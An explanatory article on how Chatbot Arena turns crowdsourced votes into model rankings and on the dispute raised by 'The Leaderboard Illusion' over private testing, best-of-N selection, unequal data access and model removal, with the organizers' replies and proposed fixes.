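# Chatbot Arena and "The Leaderboard Illusion": how far crowdsourced rankings of language models can be trusted

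## How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by the votes of its visitors. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, and in January 2026 it became Arena. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the site has collected more than 10 million votes, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch a model. In April 2025 researchers, most of them at the AI company Cohere, published the paper "The Leaderboard Illusion", which argued that the ranking favoured a few large companies. The organizers rejected much of it, and the dispute is over details of how votes become ranks.

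### One battle

In *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founding paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call each comparison a battle. The site suggests no questions, so visitors write whatever prompt they like. The platform then draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. A visitor who cannot decide may go on chatting with both, though few do; conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024. The visitor ends the battle by voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. Only then does the platform reveal the models' names. Since a visitor could ask a model who made it, the organizers filter out conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker.

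Chiang and colleagues asked voters to choose between two answers rather than score each out of ten, because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. Later evidence supports that decision. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as visitors became harder to please. Yet among the votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place.

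### Why a ranking by votes

When the site opened, language models were usually graded on fixed tests with known answers, often multiple-choice. Such tests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. But people use chatbots for open-ended work, and Chiang and colleagues argued that closed questions capture little of it. Many requests, such as a poem or a travel plan, have no single right answer. Fixed questions also leak into the text companies use to train their models, so a good score may partly reflect memorization. Having real users ask new questions and judge the answers avoids these problems.

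Chatbot Arena's ranking reflects the limits of its users. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. Their conversations spanned more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, warned that chats on the site may not resemble professional use, and noted that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety.

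They also checked the visitors' votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of battles again, blind, taking three to five minutes over each and checking facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, compared with 79% to 90% agreement between the experts. Most of the shortfall came from visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Careless voting narrowed GPT-4-Turbo's lead over the much weaker Llama-2-13B but didn't change the winner. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the visitors' votes, compared with 87% and 89% of the two experts' votes.

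### From votes to points

A plain win rate would flatter any model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore fits the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank athletes and players of online games. It gives every competitor a single number for strength, written ξ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

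A program then searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Because only differences count, the zero point is arbitrary. For display, the organizers stretch the numbers and add a constant:

Arena score = (400 / ln 10) × ξ + constant

The factor is about 173.7. On the resulting scale, a model rated 100 points above another should beat it 64% of the time, and a model rated 400 points above should win ten times for every loss.

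The 400 comes from Elo, the chess rating system that the site used at first. Before each game, Elo computes an expected result for A, between 0 and 1. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (result − expectation), where K is a fixed step size, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected win does. The final ratings depend on the order of the games, and recent games count most. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. A model with fixed parameters doesn't change, so an old battle is as informative about it as a new one, and the Bradley-Terry fit uses all the battles at once. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it was better for statistical estimation.

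The platform draws some pairs of models more often than others. The founding paper proposes favouring pairs whose result is still uncertain. In simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates to a given precision, while random drawing needed 6,800. For the scores themselves, it needed only slightly fewer votes than random drawing, 16,400 against 17,200. The fit weights each vote in inverse proportion to its pair's chance of appearing, so that the favoured pairs do not dominate.

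Ties are harder to score than wins and losses. A tie can be counted as half a win for each model, but Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that the rating method does not properly account for ties, which are a notable share of the votes. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Arena, is one of the paper's authors.

### What the formula takes for granted

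*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which argues against the ranking, first sets out the assumptions behind the method, among them that the votes behind a score are an unbiased sample of the model's results. If a provider (a company or laboratory that enters models) could collect several sets of votes and publish only the luckiest, the formula would not correct for it.

The formula also assumes a single order of strength. If A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at three to one, then A must beat C at six to one, whether or not the two ever meet. But the relative strength of real models varies by topic. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations, which correspond to gaps of roughly 585 and 23 Arena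 points. These figures are rough because each rests on only 30 prompts, but sampling error can't explain a difference that large. A single Arena score is therefore an average over whatever visitors happen to ask, and a different mix of questions can change it.

Finally, the comparisons must form a connected network. If older models had only been compared with other older models, and newer models only with newer ones, the votes would rank the models within each group but not across the two groups. A few battles between the groups would link them only weakly, because every comparison between an older and a newer model would depend on those few battles.

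### How much of a rank is luck

Even if all of this holds, votes are noisy and the leading models are close. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or an average of about 3 points between adjacent ranks.

If a model has 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, each vote is a coin toss, and the standard error of ξ after n votes is 2/√n, here 0.037. Multiplying by 173.7 gives a standard error of a little over 6 points, or a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. The true error is somewhat larger, because this calculation treats the opponents' strengths as exact. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 9 points, which is small enough to clearly separate first place from twentieth, but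 not neighbours 3 points apart. Reliably separating those neighbours would take around 100,000 votes for each model, while Hays and colleagues put the usual number at thousands to tens of thousands.

The founding paper's solution was to let models share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay wholly above its own. Since November 2025, Arena has instead given each model a unique "raw rank" and a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow. The spread is more useful than the raw rank for choosing between two models near the top, but it accounts only for random variation in the votes, so a biased sample can still produce a narrow interval around the wrong score.

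Deliberate false votes are another risk. Chiang and colleagues tested a way to detect them by comparing each user's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 users whose inputs were repetitive or meaningless and 25 ordinary users. The stricter setting flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 users with repetitive or meaningless inputs.

### From research project to company

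The site began within LMSYS, a research collective that also produced the language model Vicuna. LMSYS moved it to its own address in September 2024 to give it more independence, as *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) explained. On 17 April 2025, the founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both from Berkeley, lead the company, which they founded with Stoica.

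In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. According to The Next Web, the service's annualized revenue was $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the second figure is a current rate scaled up to a year, not a year's contracted income. Reuters reported that the company raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, three times its valuation eight months earlier. It raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round co-led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena counted more than 5 million monthly users when it took its present name.

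The company therefore earns money from firms whose products it ranks, a conflict of interest that TechCrunch highlights in its headline, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The tie is older than the company, since the founding paper thanks Google and Microsoft, among others, for support. When it announced the company, Arena pledged never to favour or disfavour a provider and argued that its business depends on neutrality. It does have a real incentive to be neutral, because a ranking that nobody trusted would be of little use to the laboratories, but that incentive is weaker where outsiders can't easily see favours. On its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena points to its open ranking code and its release of a fraction of the data. Outsiders can use these to check the calculations on the published votes, but not what happened in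 the rest. The critics have a stake too. "The Leaderboard Illusion" has thirteen authors, eight of whom work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, and the paper discloses this.

Arena now also ranks agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line or a web search, without using votes between two answers. It assigns models to sessions at random and compares the results. At its launch, the agent ranking averaged five signals: whether users marked a task as done, whether they praised or complained, whether the agent carried out corrections, how fast it recovered from failed commands, and whether it called tools that do not exist. Arena's *Coding Index* of 22 November 2026 covered 69 models and more than a million sessions, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place. The 2025 dispute concerned the older ranking of chat models by votes.

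### Three questions about one number

Much of the argument over Arena conflates three separate questions. The first is statistical, and is whether the score accurately estimates how often a model wins votes. The second is whether the rules let every provider test models, appear on the leaderboard and collect data on the same terms. The third is whether winning votes shows that a model is capable. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what people take it to measure. Even if the score were exact and the rules were the same for every provider, a model could still win votes through charm.

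In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organizers maintain that any sizeable gain in score requires a substantially better model, and they deny giving large laboratories preferential treatment. Singh and colleagues argue that private testing, selective publication and unequal access to data favour a few providers, so that a high rank partly reflects adaptation to Arena rather than general quality. Critics of voting itself argue that a model can win votes with a pleasing manner without being more capable. They can point to the Llama 4 variant that Meta entered in April 2025, which the organizers themselves described as customized for human preference, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

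## Private testing and selective disclosure

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena's visitors. These private variants appear in ordinary battles under code names, and Arena reports their scores only to the company. Singh and colleagues object that a company can enter many variants and publish only the highest score, a practice known as best-of-N selection.

Their complaint grew out of Cohere's dealings with Arena. Cohere entered an open-weight model, Aya Expanse, in October 2024, and its researchers noticed that the model appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. When they asked the organizers about this in November, they learned that some providers were privately testing several variants. They then began a systematic study with co-authors from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions, and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. In the conference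 abstract, Singh and colleagues attribute the most private variants to "one provider", whereas in the earlier abstract they name Meta.

### How the researchers counted private variants

The study covers about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. Most of the battles come from data Arena had already published, and 43,729 come from records of Cohere's own models that Arena supplied on request. These records could not reveal private testing, because the organizers apparently remove battles with private variants before they release data. LMSYS (2024) had committed in its testing policy to releasing such battles too, with the variant labelled "anonymous".

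From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles themselves, using a script that opened about 150 a day. In each battle, the script sent both models a prompt such as "Who are you?", then a question with an obvious answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The site then displayed the models' names or code names. Arena filters out conversations that name a model or its maker, so these votes should not have counted toward the scores.

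The researchers attributed a model to a company when its answers consistently named that company. On the main leaderboard they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Reka, a small start-up, had one. Cohere had four, which it had entered for the study itself, and university laboratories had none. In about 500 further battles on the vision leaderboard, where visitors ask about images, the researchers found another 16 variants from Meta, for a total of 43.

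These counts could be too low. At 150 battles a day, the script could miss a variant that Arena seldom draws, and it did not cover the leaderboards for code. The researchers could not attribute 14 other private models to a provider. The three months also included the run-up to a Meta launch, so the counts would understate private testing by a provider preparing a summer launch.

These counts could also be too high, since models can be wrong about who made them. Arena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt on to another company's model, mostly answered that they were ChatGPT. Three of the 43 attributions to Meta rest on a single answer. Two code names can also refer to the same model, and Cohere itself entered one model under two names. Still, most of Meta's variants named the company at least ten times, and Arena disputed six of the paper's claims but not the figure of 27.

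### Why the best of several scores is too high

An Arena score reflects a model's real ability to win votes plus some luck. A provider that tests one variant is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, but one that tests several and keeps the highest score will tend to keep a lucky one, even if all the variants are equally good.

Singh and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let F(x) be the chance that a single score comes out at x or below. The best of N independent scores is at or below x only if all N of them are, which has probability F(x)^N. Where F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, F(x)^N is smaller, so the best score is more likely than a single score to exceed x. The expected gain is the area between the two curves:

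E[best of N] − E[one score] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

This is above zero whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten is 1.54 above, and the best of 27 is about 2.0 above.

The gain in points therefore depends on how widely the scores vary. The paper's simulation is weak on this point, because the revised version of May 2025 gives two conflicting results. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. The two results cannot both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants never lowers the expected maximum. The first would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. The organizers criticized a figure of 100 points, so the box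 is probably left over from the first version.

### Cohere's live tests

In March 2025 the researchers also tried the method on Arena itself. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that can answer questions about images, without telling the organizers that the two were identical. One scored 1052, with a margin of error of 21 to 22 points, and the other 1069, with a margin of 19 to 23. Four other models ranked between them. The researchers stopped at two copies to avoid using up visitors' votes.

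A gap of this size could easily arise by chance. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two copies of one model would land 17 or more points apart about one time in four. Arena made the same point, noting that the intervals overlap and that the researchers had left them out, and the revised paper includes them. But identical models would be expected to have overlapping intervals, so the overlap does not answer the objection that a provider could publish the 1069, drop the 1052 and pass four competitors without improving its model.

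The second test used two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. One scored 1097 (with a margin of 25 to 29 points) and the other 1059 (with a margin of 18 to 23), and nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little more than two standard errors, so some of it is probably real. Singh and colleagues consider this test the more realistic of the two, because developers usually have to choose among several candidates of similar overall quality.

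### The organizers' reply

Arena first responded on X that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed by this answer because a provider can see the scores before choosing which variant to release. He asked for a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its provider had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

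In its longer reply, Arena denied having an unstated policy and pointed to rules it had published on 1 March 2024. In those rules, LMSYS said that providers could test an unreleased model anonymously, and that it would share the result with them privately and then remove the model. The rules describe testing one model and don't mention testing several variants at once. Arena promised to state in a future version that every provider may test several at once.

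Arena denied favouring large laboratories. It wrote that any provider may submit as many variants as it likes while there is capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That comparison leaves out Meta and Google, the two heaviest users of private testing by the paper's count, and Cohere's total includes variants entered for the study.

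It is harder to establish whether smaller providers knew they could ask for parallel testing. Singh and colleagues infer from the absence of university models that only some providers had heard of it. This is weak evidence, because a university group with one finished model has little to compare. LMArena attributes the differences between providers to how much each values human preferences. Cohere's experience is stronger evidence, because the company had been entering models since March 2024 and learned of the practice only when it raised another matter in November.

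Arena wrote that the simulation drew numbers from bell curves with an arbitrary variance, so the 100-point gain reflected that choice and nothing about the platform. Arena's own simulation, initialized with real data from the platform, gave a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and the gain shrank towards zero as fresh votes came in. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena added that the original simulation had combined luck in the votes with real differences between variants, and that helping providers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

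The revised paper addresses part of this criticism. Singh and colleagues now describe a simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, and an appendix treats identical and differing variants separately. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, they calculate a gain of 17.7 points. Their formula multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln N), which overestimates the gain when there are so few variants. The exact value for a normal distribution is about 14 points. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone therefore differ by only a few points. Singh, Nan and colleagues presented the private-testing finding and the live tests again in their conference slides.

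### Luck and real strength

The remaining disagreement is over what to count as bias. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, so that chance in the voting adds an error with a standard deviation of 6.3 points to each score. Suppose also that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the best of the 27 scores about 2.0 × 21 = 42 points above the average variant.

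Luck and real strength contribute to that gain in proportion to their variances. The real share is 20² / (20² + 6.3²), or 91%. On average, then, about 38 of the 42 points are real vote-winning strength and 4 are selection bias in the strict sense, which fresh votes would remove. If the variants are identical, the gain is about 13 points and all of it is luck. Fewer votes make luck more important, as these further cases for 27 variants show:

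| Real spread between variants | Votes per variant | Average gain | Real strength | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3,000 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 3,000 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 3,000 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 0 points | 1,000 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 20 points | 1,000 | 46 | 35 | 11 |

Arena does not publish the scores of private variants, so outsiders cannot tell which row comes closest to Meta's case. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two larger models is consistent with a real spread of 20 points, but one pair of models is far from enough to establish that spread.

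Singh and colleagues count the whole 42 points as bias, while the organizers count only the 4. The organizers are right as far as accuracy is concerned. If the provider releases the winning variant, its score will stay about 38 points above the average variant's however many people vote, because that model does win more votes. Arena's *FAQ* adds that companies compare many versions privately anyway, and that testing them on the site gives the public a say.

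The critics have the stronger case on equal treatment. In another of their simulations, a provider with a weaker family of models tests many of them and publishes the best, while a provider with a stronger family submits only one. The weaker family ranks higher. A reader of the leaderboard would naturally conclude that the first provider builds better models, when it actually tested more of them. More votes would not correct that impression, because the selected model's score is accurate.

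The luck fades as new votes come in, but how fast depends on what Arena does with the test votes. At the time of the dispute, Arena published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from testing, so the first public score could rest on the same votes that had led the provider to choose that variant. If those votes stay in the calculation, a variant that gained 11 points by luck over 3,000 test votes would keep about 6.6 of them after 2,000 new votes, and about 1 after 27,000. Hays and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the public score uses only votes cast after release. Arena can restrict a score by date. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

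### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every privately tested variant, with no option to withdraw it, and limit how many variants a provider can test, for example to three at a time. Arena adopted neither recommendation. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, Arena lets providers test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", gives them the results privately and allows them to withdraw an unreleased model during the test. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. The rules are now explicit, which settles the complaint about an unstated policy, but they do not require anyone to disclose how many variants a provider tested before a score was published.

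Arena limits private testing only indirectly, and only across all providers combined. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so private variants can fill at most 40% of the places in battles. A single provider could still hold most of that share. Arena is stricter about models that are already public. Once it starts testing one, the provider cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

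The main reform is a warning label. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than 10 variants had been tested in parallel. The label it introduced on 18 September 2025, "preliminary", covers more models because it applies to any model tested anonymously before release. But Arena now keeps the label until there are "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number, and does not specify whether the test votes then drop out of the score. The label is most useful in the first days after a launch, because a model can enter the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes, and with that many votes the best of 27 identical variants would gain 22 points.

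### Copies entered in the open

Providers would still gain an advantage from several tries if Arena banned private testing. Hays and colleagues, at MIT, considered a provider that releases every model it enters but enters the same one more than once. They assumed that visitors vote exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, which is the most favourable case for Arena's method.

An extra copy of a model gives the provider another draw of lucky or unlucky votes, which Hays and colleagues compare to a lottery ticket. It also adds a competitor, which shifts the scores of all the other models and may help or hurt the provider. The researchers prove that this shift becomes small when there are many models and many votes for each pair. The extra copy then raises the provider's expected payoff, as long as the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard that matters to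 the provider. That leaderboard can be a narrow one, such as one for open-weight models or models below a certain price.

In the simplest example, n providers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 1/n chance of coming first. If one provider enters k copies of its model, its chance rises to k / (k + n − 1). With ten providers, entering five copies would raise that chance from 10% to 36%.

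One simulation estimated how far adding copies of a model can raise its rank. It treated Arena's published scores of 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, generated new votes, and added up to five copies of each model in turn. Adding a single copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models on average. They were much smaller on the general text leaderboard, which has more votes. The best and worst models gained almost nothing, while those in the middle, where scores are close together, could pass several others with a few extra points. The simulation does not allow ties, which matches Arena's current raw ranks but ignores the rank spread shown beside them.

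Hays and colleagues propose a remedy they call You-Rank-We-Rank. Each provider lists its own models from best to worst, and if a model scores higher than one listed above it, the platform lowers its score to match. Under this rule, Cohere would have had to list one of its two copies of Aya-Vision-8B above the other in advance. It would have kept the higher score of 1069 only if it had listed that copy first. Otherwise, the platform would have lowered that score to 1052, the score of the other copy. Cohere could not have known which copy would do better, so on average it would have gained nothing by entering two.

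In the simulations, this rule almost eliminated the benefit of copies, although a few models still gained up to about two places. It also brought the ranking closer to the true order, even when providers made moderate mistakes about their own models. But providers may have reason to misreport. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one might list the open-weight model first, so that bad luck for the closed model could not drag the open-weight model out of the lead among open-weight models. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each leaderboard to remove that incentive, or ignoring a provider's order for two models when the votes already separate them clearly.

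Timing is a harder problem, because models arrive on Arena one after another. A provider could enter a copy, wait for its score, and then enter another at the top of its list, repeating this until one copy scored high by chance. Hays and colleagues leave that case to future work.

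## Unequal access to votes and data, and the removal of models

Providers also get data from each private variant they test. Arena runs a battle by sending the visitor's prompt to both models. A company that serves its own model through an API, an interface that lets other programs use the model, therefore receives every prompt in that model's battles, though not the votes. At the time of the dispute, a provider could ask Arena for 20% of the battles involving its models, including the votes. Developers whose models ran on another company's servers often had only that 20%, or whatever Arena had published. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena also shares conversation data with providers of unreleased models to help them improve those models, and tells visitors that it may share their conversations.

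The amount of data a provider collects depends mainly on how many models it has on the site and how often Arena selects them. Singh and colleagues report that when Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts reaching it rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### Who received the data

Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of Arena's data from the battles its public models appeared in. Each battle sends one prompt to two models, so Arena's roughly 3 million votes covered about 6 million answers. OpenAI's models produced 20.4% of the answers and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, produced 29.7%, 41 fully open-source models produced 8.9%, and proprietary models produced 61.4% in total. A provider that produced a fifth of the answers could have received the prompts from up to two fifths of all battles. The estimate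 excludes private variants, so it probably understates the shares of the providers that tested the most of them. It also overstates how much data open-weight developers received when someone else hosted their models.

Chatbot Arena's organizers put the share of open models at 40.9% in statistics they published on 27 April 2025. They contrasted this with the 8.8% given in the first version of "The Leaderboard Illusion", a figure that left out open-weight families such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The paper calls a model open-source if its licence is permissive, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, and open-weight if its licence is more restrictive, such as Llama's. The two groups add up to 38.6%, about two points below the organizers' figure, so the two sides nearly agree on the share of open models.

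Proprietary models got more data per model. Their 61.4%, spread over about 120 models, comes to 0.51% each, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open-source one. The difference between developers is much larger. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. Llama and Gemma, which count as open, account for part of that 62.8%.

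Arena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best. The policy is sensible for a site that depends on volunteers, and close contests at the top need the most votes. But it also sends most of the new data to providers that are already ahead. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena instead to favour pairs of models whose relative ranking was uncertain, as its founding paper had proposed, and saw no sign that it was doing so.

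"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports the sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which a given model appears. In its scripted battles, the highest rate on any day was 34% for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. These maxima are rough because the samples are small. OpenAI's comes from 34 of 100 battles on 28 February 2025, the day after GPT-4.5 came out, and Reka's from 5 of 151, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 25% to 44% for OpenAI and from 1% to 8% for Reka. Picking the highest of many rates also favours rates that are high by chance, as best-of-N selection does, and Google had about 25 models in the sample while Reka had one. Even so, chance alone can't explain the tenfold difference between Reka and either OpenAI or Google.

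### What the data is worth

Unequal access to data distorts the ranking only if the data helps a model win. To test whether it does, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, multilingual text, mathematics and code. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 demanding prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o picked the better answer to each prompt. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

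| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the 112% gain reported in the paper's abstract), and most of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data.

The organizers objected that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not evidence about Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained to do well on the test, which could learn to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly without pleasing people to the same degree. A rise from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, and the experiment gives no reason to expect a gain that large from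 human voters.

The experiment shows that a small model can learn from Arena conversations to give answers that an AI judge prefers on Arena's kind of prompt, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, stays about the same. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU score as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model adapted to Arena without improving in general. That inference is weaker, because a multiple-choice test would barely measure clearer explanations or better writing. A fourth version, trained on ordinary chat data from another source, would have shown whether Arena's data was special. The researchers consider their estimate conservative, because they did not tune the mixture and some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data. But those companies also have plenty of other data on human preferences, so Arena's may help them less.

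Part of the benefit could come from seeing the same questions again. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% if near-copies count. Arena's earlier *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and reports that about 75% of each day's prompts resembled nothing from an earlier day. The remaining 25% is a higher repeat rate than Singh and colleagues found because Arena compared each prompt with all earlier ones and used a looser standard of similarity. Many of the repeats were greetings, or stock puzzles such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Arena removes repeated greetings before it calculates the ranking, which limits what a provider can gain by memorizing them.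 Recent data is probably more useful for learning what kinds of question visitors ask.

Whether such training is unfair is debatable. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) distinguishes training on the test's questions, which is clearly wrong, from training on the kind of task it sets, which can be a legitimate way to serve users better. He thinks the unfairness is that some providers can do far more of it than others. Capping new data would preserve the lead of providers that have already collected it, so he proposes that Arena publish all its data. LMArena (2025) had released 1.5 million prompts by its second anniversary. Publishing everything would narrow the gap further, but a company with its own API would still see each prompt as soon as a visitor sent it.

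### Models that stop appearing

A provider's supply of data ends when Arena stops showing its model. Singh and colleagues looked at 243 public models between 3 March and 23 April 2025 and found that 205 averaged ten battles or fewer. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. The researchers describe the 205 as cases of "silent deprecation", in which Arena cuts a model's sampling rate to nearly zero without listing it as retired. By their count, Arena removed 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models.

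These figures don't quite match the breakdown in the paper's appendix. According to the appendix, Arena had officially retired 30% of proprietary and 2.4% of open-weight models, and had silently removed 86.6% of open-weight and 87.8% of open-source ones. The figures are consistent only if the 205 include the official retirements, which leaves about 167 silent removals, and if the main text has swapped the two percentages for open models. On that reading, the overall removal rates are fairly close, but Arena silently removed about half of the proprietary models and nearly nine in ten of the open ones. This may be partly because companies switch off their old models, which forces Arena to retire them officially, while anyone can keep hosting an open-weight model.

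The rules at the time allowed Arena to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a better model at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues complained that nobody could audit such a rule, and proposed retiring the bottom 30% of each licence group instead. Arena did not adopt that proposal, but it promised to mark retired models, and its 2026 policy says that a public list records all of them. The policy also says that Arena typically samples public models uniformly, with more battles for new and leading ones.

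### How removal could change the order

A retired model's old battles still count toward its own score and the scores of the models it was compared with. This can distort the rankings because the kinds of questions visitors ask change over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

The first simulation in "The Leaderboard Illusion" has four models, A to D, and two tasks. The first 1,000 battles come mostly from task 1, where B beats D 90% of the time. The next 1,000 shift towards task 2, where B beats D only 20% of the time. If all four models stay, the fitted scores average over both phases. If D is removed after the first phase, the ranking changes. D scores too low because its stronger results on task 2 are missing. B and C score too high because they avoid losses to D. A scores too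 low because it misses wins against D, which it beats 80% of the time on task 2.

According to Arena's policy, its scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling rates. Its weighting of votes corrects for uneven sampling, but it cannot make up for battles that never took place, such as D's on task 2.

The second simulation tests how restricting which models meet affects the ranking. It uses seven models with true scores from 1000 to 1450 and 2,000 battles. When every model can meet every other, the fit recovers the true order. When the researchers allow only certain pairs, the four models with true scores of 1200 and below come out in the wrong order. In the extreme case, where two groups never meet or one group wins every battle between them, the fit has no unique finite solution, because one group's scores can all keep rising together without making the recorded votes less probable.

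Both simulations show that removing models can distort a ranking, but they don't measure how much it has distorted Arena's. The first changes the gap between B and D by more than 600 points and removes a quarter of the models at once. The second assumes a sparse network, and the paper does not show that Arena's network is that sparse.

In tests on real votes, removing some models changed the ranking of the others. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the ranking from a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, leaving out one family of models at a time. The remaining models moved by one to four places relative to each other. Deleting the same number of random battles explained some of these shifts but not all. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) removed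 the most influential model from a set of 57,477 votes on 64 models, and 28 models changed places, by up to ten positions. Both tests deleted the removed models' past battles, which Arena keeps, so they can't show how much error Arena's own removals cause.

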